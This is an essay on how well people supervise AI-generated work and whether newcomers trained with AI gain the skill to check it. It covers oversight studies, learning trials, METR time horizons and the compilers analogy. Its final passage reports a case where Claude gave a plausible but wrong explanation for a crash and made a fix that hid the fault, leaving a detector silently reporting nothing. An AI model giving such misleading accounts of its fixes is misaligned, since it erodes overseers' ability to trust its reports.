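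Records of what participants did show that they did more than run the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of those, the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. Participants produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases. They recognised the fault in 30 of these, but in the other five they did not see what the evidence meant.

Participants also improved quickly. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did not check more often, but more of their checks tested something the task required. Three tasks are too few to make someone a much better programmer, so part of checking must be a skill separate from programming, such as thinking of the case that would break the code. Participants may also have become suspicious, as one said he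 had.

A check can fail even when the person could easily have done the work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent calculated how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Any of the participants could have done the sum, but they complained that the agent's record of its steps was long and repetitive.

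The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. The participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. Each study had only 12 people, so these results are tentative, but they fit what happened in *Looks Fine to Me*.

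### Delegating only what one can check

If people knew which AI answers they could judge, they could give AI only those tasks and do the rest themselves. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil with between four months and two years of experience. The participants said they decided whether to use AI mainly by whether they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." They typically gave AI page layouts, routine database operations and automated tests, and kept decisions about architecture and business rules for themselves.

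Two of them described breaking the rule. An intern used AI to add Google Maps to a product without understanding the subject, had a colleague review the code and still felt uneasy. A junior developer at a financial technology company let AI write a business rule that he had not mastered. The client noticed a mistake in it, and the team had to undo the changes. His company set its deadlines assuming that staff used AI, so he may not have had time to learn the business rule first.

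A newcomer who follows the rule is a fairly safe supervisor, which counts against the fear that juniors will accept whatever AI gives them. But the evidence is self-reports from 13 people, many of whom the researchers found through personal contacts. When asked about dependence on AI, nearly all said that it happens to people in general but denied that it had happened to them. They may also overstate how carefully they check.

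The rule also works only if people can tell what they are able to check, but most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were confident about the defects they missed. And it depends on having learned some things without AI. A newcomer who had never done any part of the work could not safely delegate anything under the rule. Osano proposes the same rule for mathematics students and concludes that they should understand enough to check a class of problems before they routinely hand it to AI.

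### Longer tasks, and fewer ways to check them

The experiments used small tasks, but AI agents now complete much larger ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

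The trend is better established than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon is also shorter when a higher success rate is required. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of METR's 2025 data in which the horizon for 80% success was about a quarter of the horizon for 50%. If that ratio still held, a horizon of 27 hours at 50% would be about seven hours at 80%.

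Twenty-seven hours of work is more than three working days, so a reviewer may receive all at once what a colleague would have handed over in stages, with questions along the way. If reviewing takes a tenth of the time the work would have taken a person, the reviewer needs 2.7 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at its present rate, it will grow about tenfold in a year, to 270 hours, and the review would take 27 hours. Reviewers under pressure would then rely more on summaries and tests, since people in the aquarium study found even a much shorter record tiresome to read.

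These horizons come from tasks whose answers a person or program can check, where reviewers need the least skill. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers can train a model on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, but they have less to train on when success is harder to define.

METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*). METR could tell the tests were useless because its staff design such tests themselves. A new employee who had never designed one might have accepted some of them.

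As AI takes over more of the work that tests can check, the checking left to people will increasingly be the kind that takes the most knowledge. A supervisor who never learned the work is therefore likely to lose the easiest part of the job first.

### How much a better AI makes up for a weaker checker

A more reliable AI leaves fewer errors to find, so the reviewer's skill makes less difference. Suppose an office receives 500 outputs from an AI, and an expert catches 60% of the errors while a novice catches 30%. These rates are invented, but the gap is no wider than the one between advanced programmers and beginners in *Looks Fine to Me*.

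| Accuracy of the AI | Errors in 500 outputs | Missed by the expert | Missed by the novice | Extra errors with the novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| 95% | 25 | 10 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| 99% | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The novice always misses 75% more errors than the expert, but the number of extra errors falls from 15 to 1.5 as the AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%. A novice with the 99% system lets through fewer errors than an expert with the 90% system, 3.5 compared with 20. The novice matches that expert once the AI is about 94.3% accurate. An office choosing between a better AI and a better reviewer may therefore prevent more errors by choosing the AI, as long as the errors are equally serious and the number of outputs stays the same.

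The office may well respond to the better system by producing more. If it produces 5,000 outputs instead of 500, the AI again makes 50 errors and the novice again misses 35. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch, which would lower both reviewers' catch rates. For example, an AI that no longer invents legal cases may still overlook a relevant one.

People also check less when they trust a system more. In Trattner's mathematical model (*Verification Learning Theory*, 2026), a person becomes less likely to examine the evidence as the assistant seems more reliable, unless the task cannot be done without examining it. Trattner has only simulated the model, but earlier experiments on automated aids support this assumption. *Looks Fine to Me* also offers a hint of the effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when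 a correct piece of work came in between, although that group had only six people.

If the expert grows so used to the 99% system that their catch rate drops from 60% to 20%, they miss four errors, slightly more than the 3.5 missed by a novice who is still paying attention. When errors are rare, attention can matter as much as knowledge, and knowledge does not guarantee attention. Still, even with no checking, the 99% system would let through only five errors, a quarter of what the alert expert misses with the 90% system.

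The table leaves out the possibility that reviewers spoil good work. Suppose each reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs. With the 90% system, this adds 4.5 errors, fewer than the 15 the novice removes or the 30 the expert removes. With the 99% system, it adds about five, while the novice removes only 1.5 and the expert three, so both reviewers would make the work worse. To improve the 99% system's work, the expert would have to spoil fewer than about six in every 1,000 correct outputs, and the novice fewer than about three. Bainbridge's doubt about letting human judgement overrule a computer also applies to a reviewer who makes more mistakes than the AI.

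## Do people who learn with generative AI fail to form the skill?

Most of the experts who now check AI's work learned to do that work before generative AI existed. Whether their successors will know as much depends on what people learn when AI does part of the practice. Researchers study this by letting some learners use AI while others work without it, then testing both groups without AI. Several of these trials found that AI users learned less, but a few found that they learned more.

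### Good work with AI, weaker results without it

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. According to InfoQ (2026), most were junior, all had used Python weekly for at least a year, and none knew Trio. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned the developers to work with or without an AI assistant. Each developer completed two coding tasks, then took a quiz without AI on concepts, code reading and debugging.

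The developers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The AI users were not significantly faster, either. Fan (2026) reviews such trials in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* and puts the gap in scores at 0.74 standard deviations, which would rank the average AI user about 23rd from the bottom among 100 people who had learned without AI.

The gap was widest in debugging. People who receive working code miss the practice of finding mistakes they would have made writing it by hand. Debugging is also the part of the quiz closest to a supervisor's job, and Anthropic ran the trial partly because people will still need to catch AI's errors. But the quiz covered one library, Trio, and came soon after the tasks. The AI users might have caught up after a week of ordinary work with it.

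The difference between doing a task and learning it was even clearer at the Boston Consulting Group. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, 2024) tested consultants there on data science tasks outside their job. Half had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and a short lesson in using it. The other half had a lesson in using websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each person attempted two of three 90-minute tasks, all designed so that ChatGPT alone would get them wrong.

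Among the 487 consultants who finished, those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding than those without it, 20 higher on statistics and 18 higher on prediction. They came close to the firm's own data scientists on coding and statistics. Everyone then answered five questions without ChatGPT, one of which asked for the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses. The ChatGPT users did no better than the others.

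Wiles and colleagues found that consultants who had worked with AI did no better or worse on questions afterward than those who had worked with websites, so there is no sign that using AI reduced learning. They also concluded that the consultants had kept little or no knowledge, but this goes further than their data. They hadn't asked the questions beforehand, so they could not tell how much either group had learned.

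The ChatGPT users did become worse at judging the tool. The researchers showed everyone four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, and the ChatGPT users rated its chances of solving them 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the others did. GPT-4 is long out of date, but people who have just succeeded with a newer system may also trust it too much.

Other trials in Fan's review measured a clear loss. In experiments by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, people did better while they had AI, but without it they did about 0.42 standard deviations worse than those who had never had it. In Barcaui's trial of 120 students, the loss was still there after 45 days. Students who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test than those who had studied in the traditional way.

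### Patent lawyers after three months

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026), Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues followed patent lawyers through three months of their normal work. The claims in a patent application define what the patent protects, and lawyers usually need years of practice under a senior colleague to write claims that will stand up in court.

A detailed Korean summary, Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, describes the experiment's design. Of the 133 patent lawyers, who worked at 11 American firms, 90 were randomly given an AI writing tool and 43 worked without generative AI. The tool could rewrite passages, comment on a draft as an expert or a reader might, and check a document for inconsistencies.

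Both groups drafted part of a patent application after about 10 days and another, harder one after about 90, and only the AI group could use the tool. At the end, everyone corrected an error-filled, AI-generated draft without using AI, a task close to supervising an AI. The lawyers had to catch, for example, words such as "must" or "essential", which can needlessly narrow a patent's protection. Attorneys from another firm scored the work without knowing who had used AI.

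With AI, the lawyers' drafts scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90. Juniors, who had less than seven years' experience, gained the most. On the test without AI, the AI group still scored 0.32 higher on average, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). That lead came from the seniors, who scored 0.45 higher than seniors who had worked without AI. The juniors gained nothing on average, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that more of their scores were high and more were low.

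Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*). He argued that only lawyers who already had the right mental models could improve their underlying skill by working with it.

The seniors' gain is good evidence that three months with this tool did not deskill experienced lawyers. The result for juniors is much less certain, because only 24 of them finished the test, and seven of those had worked without AI. Comparing 17 people with seven gives a standard error of roughly 0.45 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a gain as large as the seniors', or an equally large loss. With so few juniors in the comparison group, one or two unusual scores could also have changed how much the junior and senior results seemed to differ.

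The plan Autor registered before the trial (Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*) allowed for up to 350 lawyers, who would critique drafts at the start and again three months later. The published trial tested this only once, at the end, so there is no measure of how well each lawyer reviewed drafts beforehand.

The choice of test may also have favoured seniors, since reviewing other people's drafts is a large part of their job. Nobody tested whether the juniors had become worse at drafting without AI, even though drafting was the work the tool had been doing for them. Lichtenberg reports that Google supplied the tool, paid for the study and employed six of the seven researchers, and that the firms draft patents for Google. These ties are a reason for caution about the reported gains, but less so about the finding that juniors did not gain.

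None of these juniors had learned patent law entirely with AI. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so even a lawyer who qualified in 2025 after three years of law school had started before then. On average, juniors who used AI did no worse on the test than juniors who did not, whereas never-skilling would lead to lower scores. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that three months is too short to establish effects on a career.

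### Trials in which AI users learned more

Four professors at the University of Minnesota tested about 100 law students past their first year. According to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, the students summarised a set of legal sources, wrote a memo applying them to a client's problem, and then revised the memo. Those who used AI for the summary did it 50% to 70% better and faster. They also did better on the client's problem, which everyone worked on without AI.

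The professors suggest that AI gave these students a stronger foundation for the analysis, but that foundation may help only in this case. A student who starts with a clear account of the relevant law will apply it better to this client, even if they are no better at reading the sources for the next one. To measure skill, the researchers would have to give the students new sources and a new client, again without AI.

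In the last stage, when everyone used AI to revise their memos, weak drafts often improved and strong ones sometimes got worse. Part of this pattern could appear without AI because graders are not perfectly consistent. An unusually high score was probably partly lucky, so the next score will tend to be lower. Still, the pattern fits the worry that a good lawyer may accept a worse sentence because the AI wrote it.

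Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, said in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the skills lawyers learn for arguing in court, such as asking for counterarguments, are the ones they need to use AI well. If he is right, the students' earlier legal training may have helped them learn from AI, much as experience seems to have helped the senior patent lawyers.

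Contractor and Reyes (2026), whose trial Fan describes, found a longer-lasting gain. They gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant, then tested everyone under supervision without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. But participants who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it, and the lasting benefit went mainly to those who had asked it to explain concepts.

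### Asking for answers or for explanations

The same division appeared among the developers who learned Trio. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to identify six ways the developers worked with the AI. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more on the quiz, and those who had it write the code scored below 40%. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the harm was also mostly to people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

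This pattern could explain why the trials disagree. People who do the thinking and use AI to fill gaps get practice and feedback, but they get neither if the AI does the thinking. This is consistent with the call-centre staff who stayed fast during outages, because they had been running every conversation themselves. It would also mean that AI need not cause never-skilling, as long as learners do the thinking themselves.

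However, the learners chose how to use the AI, and the more motivated ones may have chosen to ask questions. Two different explanations would produce the same averages and gap. In the invented figures below, half the AI users ask for explanations and half delegate.

| | Score if they had learned without AI | Score after learning with AI | Loss from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the way of using AI makes no difference** | | | |
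| Keen learners, who ask for explanations | 82% | 65% | 17 points |
| Other learners, who delegate | 52% | 35% | 17 points |
| **If the way of using AI makes all the difference** | | | |
| Learners who ask for explanations | 67% | 65% | 2 points |
| Learners who delegate | 67% | 35% | 32 points |

Both halves of the table match the trial's averages of 67% without AI and 50% with it, but they lead to opposite advice. Persuading learners who delegate to ask for explanations would not help them if the way they use AI has no effect, but would raise their scores by 30 points if it explains the whole gap in scores between them and learners who already ask. The actual gain is probably somewhere between zero and 30 points.

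Even the best AI users in the trial scored only about as well as the average participant who worked without AI. If those AI users were more eager to learn, they might have scored higher without it.

A trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students comes closer to an answer, because the researchers decided what kind of help each student got. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave one group an ordinary chatbot. Compared with students who had no AI, this group scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Another group had the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They scored 127% higher in practice and did about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without AI.

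Bastani and colleagues showed that the design of the tool matters, but not that hints teach more than ordinary practice, because students who did much better in practice with hints showed no detectable gain in the exam. Fan adds that assigning students a tool doesn't determine how they think, since they can click through hints without thinking at all. Fan counts three trials that randomised the design of the help and none that randomised how much of the thinking the learner does.

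In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the points deducted for help to influence how much of it people took. Their 124 participants arranged six objects according to five logical rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object, with 0.1 of a point deducted for some participants and 0.18 for others. A third group could get no help.

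Every group got faster between the two periods of solo work. The group without AI improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66 and the group with cheap help by 1.32. This order is what one would expect if help displaced practice, but even the largest difference passed only a lenient statistical test. Participants who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more. Once Wu and colleagues controlled for that share, the number of requests made no difference.

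The participants still chose how long to think, although Wu and colleagues adjusted for how well each had done at the start. The help was always right and never explained anything, so the results apply more to delegation than to conversation with a chatbot. People's speed with AI overestimated how well they would do afterwards without it, whereas the speed of people who asked for no help slightly underestimated their later performance.

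### Programmers who started with AI

All these trials lasted between an afternoon and a few months. Yao studied a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers solve practice problems and enter contests, from 2018 to 2025. GitHub Copilot launched in 2021 and ChatGPT in 2022, so some users joined before these tools existed and others joined after.

Yao could not see who used AI, so Yao looked for traces of it. Someone who pastes a problem into a chatbot and submits the answer will probably solve more problems on the first attempt, make fewer attempts at each and rarely resubmit quickly after a failure. Later entrants' practice shifted in this direction, but the timing did not cleanly match the launch of either tool.

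After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users with a one-standard-deviation stronger trace gained about 18 fewer points in their rating, the site's measure of skill. This difference was small, about 6% of the average gain over the period.

However, the trace had no significant link with slower growth among people who also appeared in the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics. Contestants qualify for these without AI and compete in person under supervision. The difference between them and ordinary users was near zero among people who had entered before AI and largest among those who entered afterwards.

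Among the later entrants who reached the collegiate contest, those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI trace tended to have higher team scores there (p = 0.055, just short of the usual standard for significance). Yao's explanation is that qualifying rounds without AI eliminated people who had relied on it to do the work, leaving those who had learned by practising with it. If so, starting with AI does not always lead to never-skilling, since some programmers who started that way have reached the top of their field without depending on it. But the data cannot show how many others might have reached the top if they had practised by hand.

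Solving many problems at the first attempt and improving slowly is an uncertain sign of AI use, because someone who chose easy problems would show the same pattern. Nobody prevents Codeforces contestants from using AI, so a rating may include help that the contestant would not have elsewhere. Ratings also compare programmers only with one another, so the average need not fall if a whole generation learned less than the one before.

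Fan describes a study that avoids this last problem by using test results. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily answer. Their results fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised ones. Other things may have changed for students in those years, but without some use of AI it is hard to explain why supervised and unsupervised results moved in opposite directions.

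### The comparison nobody has made

Most of these researchers tested whether people could do the task alone. That is the right test for jobs where people must take over by hand if the AI fails, but a supervisor usually has the AI available and needs to notice when it is wrong. A developer who scores 50% on a quiz might still find a fault by asking a second AI to explain the program, while one who scores 67% might miss it by trusting a plausible answer. The patent lawyers' test comes closest to supervision, but the lawyers had to review the draft without AI.

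A fuller test would train newcomers with and without AI, then have both groups check AI work with known errors, using whatever tools they would have on the job. The knowledge that proved to matter when people directed coding agents was knowledge of the problem, and such a test could show whether people can develop it well without manual practice.

The trials mostly used chatbots and writing assistants, which leave the user to apply the answer. Newer coding agents also apply it for the user. A learner with an agent can still ask for explanations but has less need to, so trials of chatbots may understate how much practice a newcomer would lose today.

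No study has compared people whose whole training included AI with people who trained without it. Fan knows of no system that measures how sustained AI use affects learners' unaided ability across a population. Yao's later entrants are the closest substitute, but competitive programming is a hobby for most of them, and nobody knows how they learned to code before they joined.

Such a study could hardly exist yet. A law student who started in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, could have graduated in 2026 and will not count as senior by the patent trial's standard until 2033. An American medical student who started the same year will graduate in 2027 and then spend years as a resident. By the time these people supervise others, few newcomers may still be training without AI, so researchers who want a comparison group will have to recruit it soon.

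## When is it harmless never to have learned the manual skill?

Trials may show that newcomers who train with AI lack skills that their seniors have. That would matter only if somebody still needed those skills, and people have given up many manual skills without harm. Three of these cases are close enough to professional work to compare with generative AI: writing a computer's instructions directly, doing arithmetic on paper, and finding a ship's position from the stars.

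### Programmers who never wrote machine code

Early programmers spelled out each small step a processor takes, such as copying a number from memory or adding two numbers. They often did this in assembly language, which gives each step a short name. Most programmers now write in a higher-level language such as C, and a compiler translates their code into the processor's instructions. Anil Dash, who began when people still wrote assembly, recalls in *Coding agents as the new compilers* (2026) that some experienced programmers at first checked the compiler's output. Eventually they stopped looking, and very few newcomers learned assembly. The prediction that later generations would lack the manual skill came true here, but most later programmers have never needed that skill.

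Programmers can do without learning to write machine code by hand because a compiler guarantees what computer scientists call semantic preservation, which Leroy (2009) defines exactly in *A formally verified compiler back-end*. The compiled program may do only what the original program permits. Where the language leaves a choice open, such as the order in which to work out the parts of a sum, the compiler may pick any option. But if the original prints 7, the compiled version must print 7. Printing 11 would be a fault, even if the programmer only wanted some prime number.

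Compilers sometimes produce wrong code without warning. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examined 45 bugs that had caused this in a widely used compiler. The researchers compiled 309 software packages, about 10 million lines, with and without each bug. Many of the bugs changed some of the machine code, but they caused only three failures in the packages' own tests. The tests may have missed other faults, but the researchers also examined some of the changes by hand and found that they would matter only in very unusual circumstances, if at all.

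Ordinary compilers are not reliable enough for an aircraft or a reactor. Leroy reports that makers of safety-critical software sometimes turn off the compiler's optimisations, and in extreme cases have people read the assembly code. He built a compiler, CompCert, with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a tool that writes random test programs found 79 bugs in one popular compiler and 202 in another, but none in the proved parts of CompCert. Mistakes outside those parts have still led to wrong code, according to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022). *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes how engineers now use CompCert for safety controls in nuclear power stations.

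Some people still know the lower layer. Shostack + Friends' *LLMs as Compilers* lists those who develop compilers and chips, and those who find ways to break into software. Others write code that needs properties the compiler doesn't guarantee. Cryptographic code, for example, must take the same time whatever the secret key is, or an attacker can work out the key by timing it. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) explains that programmers until recently had no good way to make a compiler ensure this, so they wrote such parts in assembly. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 6.9% of about 31,800 respondents wanted to work in assembly the following year. This measures interest rather than skill, but the specialists don't seem likely to disappear soon.

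### Arithmetic after the calculator

Calculators arrived in schools in the 1970s, and researchers soon tested whether they harmed pupils' arithmetic. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons improved their basic skills in every grade except the fourth (about age nine). Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, pooled 53 studies using similar methods. Her 2003 article found clear gains when pupils had calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use had not held pupils back.

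People often cite these findings in reply to worries about AI. *Writing code by hand is over, forever* (Capella Sánchez, 2026) reprints a 1986 newspaper photograph of mathematics teachers protesting against calculators. According to their sign, however, the teachers wanted calculators kept off only "until upper grades", so that children would learn arithmetic first. Hembree and Dessart's fourth-grade result gives them some support. Richard Smith and Arafat Kabir write in Work Shift that mental arithmetic suffered when calculators came before children had the basics.

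The studies also did not test the generational prediction, because the pupils were still learning arithmetic. They show that children can use calculators and still learn to multiply, but not how an adult who never learned would fare. Such an adult would struggle to catch slips. Someone who means to multiply 38 by 52 but types 5.2 gets 197.6 instead of 1,976. Knowing that 40 times 50 is 2,000 is enough to notice the error, so schools could drop long multiplication more safely than estimation.

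### The Navy and the stars

A navigator can find a ship's position by measuring the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant. Satellite positioning finds it to within feet. According to Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015), the US Navy's officer training programme at universities stopped teaching star navigation in 2000, and the Naval Academy stopped in 2006. "We went away from celestial navigation because computers are great," an officer at the academy told a local paper, as quoted by Fox News, adding that there was no backup.

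A Navy spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that in 2011 the service restored celestial navigation training for navigators and their assistants on surface warships. The academy followed in 2015. Its staff worried about cyber-attacks, but Arneson thinks electrical faults and failing satellites are more likely to leave a ship without a position. Michigan Public (2016) mentions a Navy ship that ran aground partly because of trouble with its electronic navigation. That accident is a weak argument for teaching celestial navigation, because a star sight is typically accurate only to a mile or so, which is enough in mid-ocean but little help close to a reef.

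Satellite positioning is reliable and its task is clear, but the Navy still wanted celestial navigation taught again, for two reasons. Every ship relies on the same satellites, so an enemy who jams or disables them affects the whole fleet. A ship in the middle of the Pacific also has only the people on board to solve a problem, whereas a programmer who suspects a compiler bug can write to a specialist and wait a week.

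The Navy restored only a little of the training. The academy added three hours of theory to an existing course, which would not make students skilled with a sextant, according to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. Nearly 600 of them a year also get some practice on summer cruises, according to Arneson. The Coast Guard Academy reversed course sooner, dropping the subject in 2005 and restoring it after 2008, the U.S. Naval Institute reports. In both services the gap was much shorter than a career, so officers who had learned the method were still around, whereas after forty years the Navy might have had to relearn it from books.

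### Four conditions

These cases suggest that a profession can safely let newcomers skip a manual skill when four things are true:

1. The system almost never makes a mistake.
2. People can state exactly what it should do.
3. Its mistakes show at the level where people still work.
4. A few specialists keep the old skill, and others can reach them in time.

Each condition weakens a premise of the generational prediction. If the system almost never fails, people rarely have to step in. If its task is exact and its mistakes are visible, people can judge its output without being able to produce it. If specialists are available, they can step in instead of the supervisor.

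Compilers meet all four conditions for most software, and so do calculators if their users can estimate. Star navigation failed the last condition, at least until 2011, and partly failed the third, because a false satellite position looks the same as a true one when no land is in sight. The Finnish accounting program also failed the last two conditions.

### Is AI the next compiler?

In January 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that "the hottest new programming language is English". Vivek Haldar developed the idea in *LLMs are compilers*, arguing that programmers who instruct a language model have moved up a level of abstraction, as earlier programmers did when they stopped writing assembly. Grady Booch, who helped create a standard notation for designing software, makes the same comparison in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering*. He recalls that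 programmers also feared for their jobs when compilers appeared. Dash expects teams to write specifications and tests and make a named person responsible for the result, without reading the code.

*OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reported that engineers at large technology companies had stopped writing code. At Capella Sánchez's company, completed changes rose from about 200 to 300 a month with no rise in bug reports. But Capella Sánchez had written code every day for 18 years before stopping. If the team's other members are similarly experienced, the figures show that people who know how to program can stop doing it by hand for several months, but not that people who never learned could run the same team.

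The most common objection is that a compiler gives the same output every time, while a language model may answer the same request differently. Trail of Bits, a computer-security firm, makes this its central argument. Haldar replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers have always built reliable things from unreliable parts.

Neither argument quite works. By Leroy's definition, a compiler could choose at random among the behaviours a program permits and still be correct, so variety alone is harmless. Haldar is right about engineering, but engineers need a way to detect when a part has failed. A short code sent with a message lets a computer detect damage and request the message again, but no such code reveals that a program does something its owner didn't want.

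Trail of Bits' own example shows how easily the argument about randomness goes wrong. The firm asked three leading models to translate a tiny C program, which adds one to a number, into Python. All three gave the same answer. The firm objected that the meaning had changed, because C doesn't define what happens when the result is too large for the computer's usual format, whereas Python produces the larger number. But C permits any result in that case, including Python's, so the translation was correct by the standard for compilers.

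Seemann (2026), in *Is AI the next layer of abstraction?*, makes a better objection. He quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1972 that the purpose of abstraction is to create "a new semantic level in which one can be absolutely precise". Ordinary language does not allow that precision. *Imprompt* (2026), which describes a language for writing prompts, concedes that even its structured instructions have no single formal meaning.

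If a shop owner asks an AI agent to add a 5% late fee to invoices unpaid after 30 days, the agent must decide whether to charge the fee on the price with or without tax, whether to charge it once or every 30 days, and whether to count from the invoice or the delivery. Eight different programs would therefore follow the instruction. If a customer owes €1,000 plus €200 in tax and pays 100 days after an invoice that came with the goods, the fee could be €50, €60, €150 or €180. Like "print a prime number", for which 7 and 11 are equally good answers, the request can be met in several ways, but here a random choice is a problem. If the owner has the program rewritten next year from the same sentence, customers may owe three times as much.

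### Making the instruction exact

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026), a paper from Harvard, shows what it takes to make an AI behave like a compiler. It presents a language in which programmers write only rules that the answer must satisfy. To get the largest number in a list, they write that the answer is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. The AI writes the program and must prove both that the program obeys the rules and that the rules allow only one answer for every input. For the list 3, 7, 5, the answer can only be 7. If the programmer forgets to say that the answer is in the list, 8 and 100 also fit, so the proof fails and the programmer learns that the instruction was vague.

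A separate program checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI or read its code. Leroy had already shown that an unreliable compiler with a formally verified checker gives as strong a guarantee as a formally verified compiler.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each completed all 256 proofs for three test programs. Claude took 21 hours, at an estimated cost of $1,026, and GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes and cost $47. The rules specify the correct answers but not how fast a program must produce them, and GPT-6 Astra's programs were much slower, taking 47.8 seconds on a set of hard Sudoku puzzles that Claude's solved in 0.13 seconds. The language also cannot yet describe programs that do several things at once, and it offers no protection against timing attacks, which are why some programmers still write assembly.

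The method moves the difficulty to deciding on the rules and writing them in logic, since somebody still has to specify that the late fee excludes tax. When Henniger and colleagues had an AI build part of their own system, failed proofs revealed four mistakes in the rules. Such proofs reveal rules that contradict each other or leave a gap, but they don't reveal that a complete and consistent set of rules describes the wrong thing.

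### What ordinary instructions leave open

Most people who use AI for professional work in late 2026 give it ordinary instructions, which do not meet the condition about exactness. Reliability is improving. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, though people also began using the tool for other kinds of work. But an AI that completes half of its longest tasks is still much less reliable than a compiler, whose mistakes hardly ever reach anyone.

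Early compilers were unreliable too, as O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* points out, and people still came to trust later ones. But compilers improved in a way that AI-written programs may not. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, calls a good compiler the product of a software community. Thousands of programmers run the same compiler, so when one of them hits a bug, the developers can fix it for everyone. Better models will make bugs in AI-written programs rarer, but the shop owner's late-fee program has only one user, so nobody else will find the ones that remain.

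Those mistakes can also look like good work. When a developer's copy of Trail of Bits' plagiarism detector crashed, Claude blamed a complicated function and rewrote it. The explanation seemed plausible even to the engineer who had written the function, and the crash stopped, so someone who checked only for the crash would have thought the problem was solved. But the detector now reported nothing at all. The crash had been caused by two files whose names differed only in a capital letter. This happened in 2025, with an older model, and the detector's tests caught the fault.

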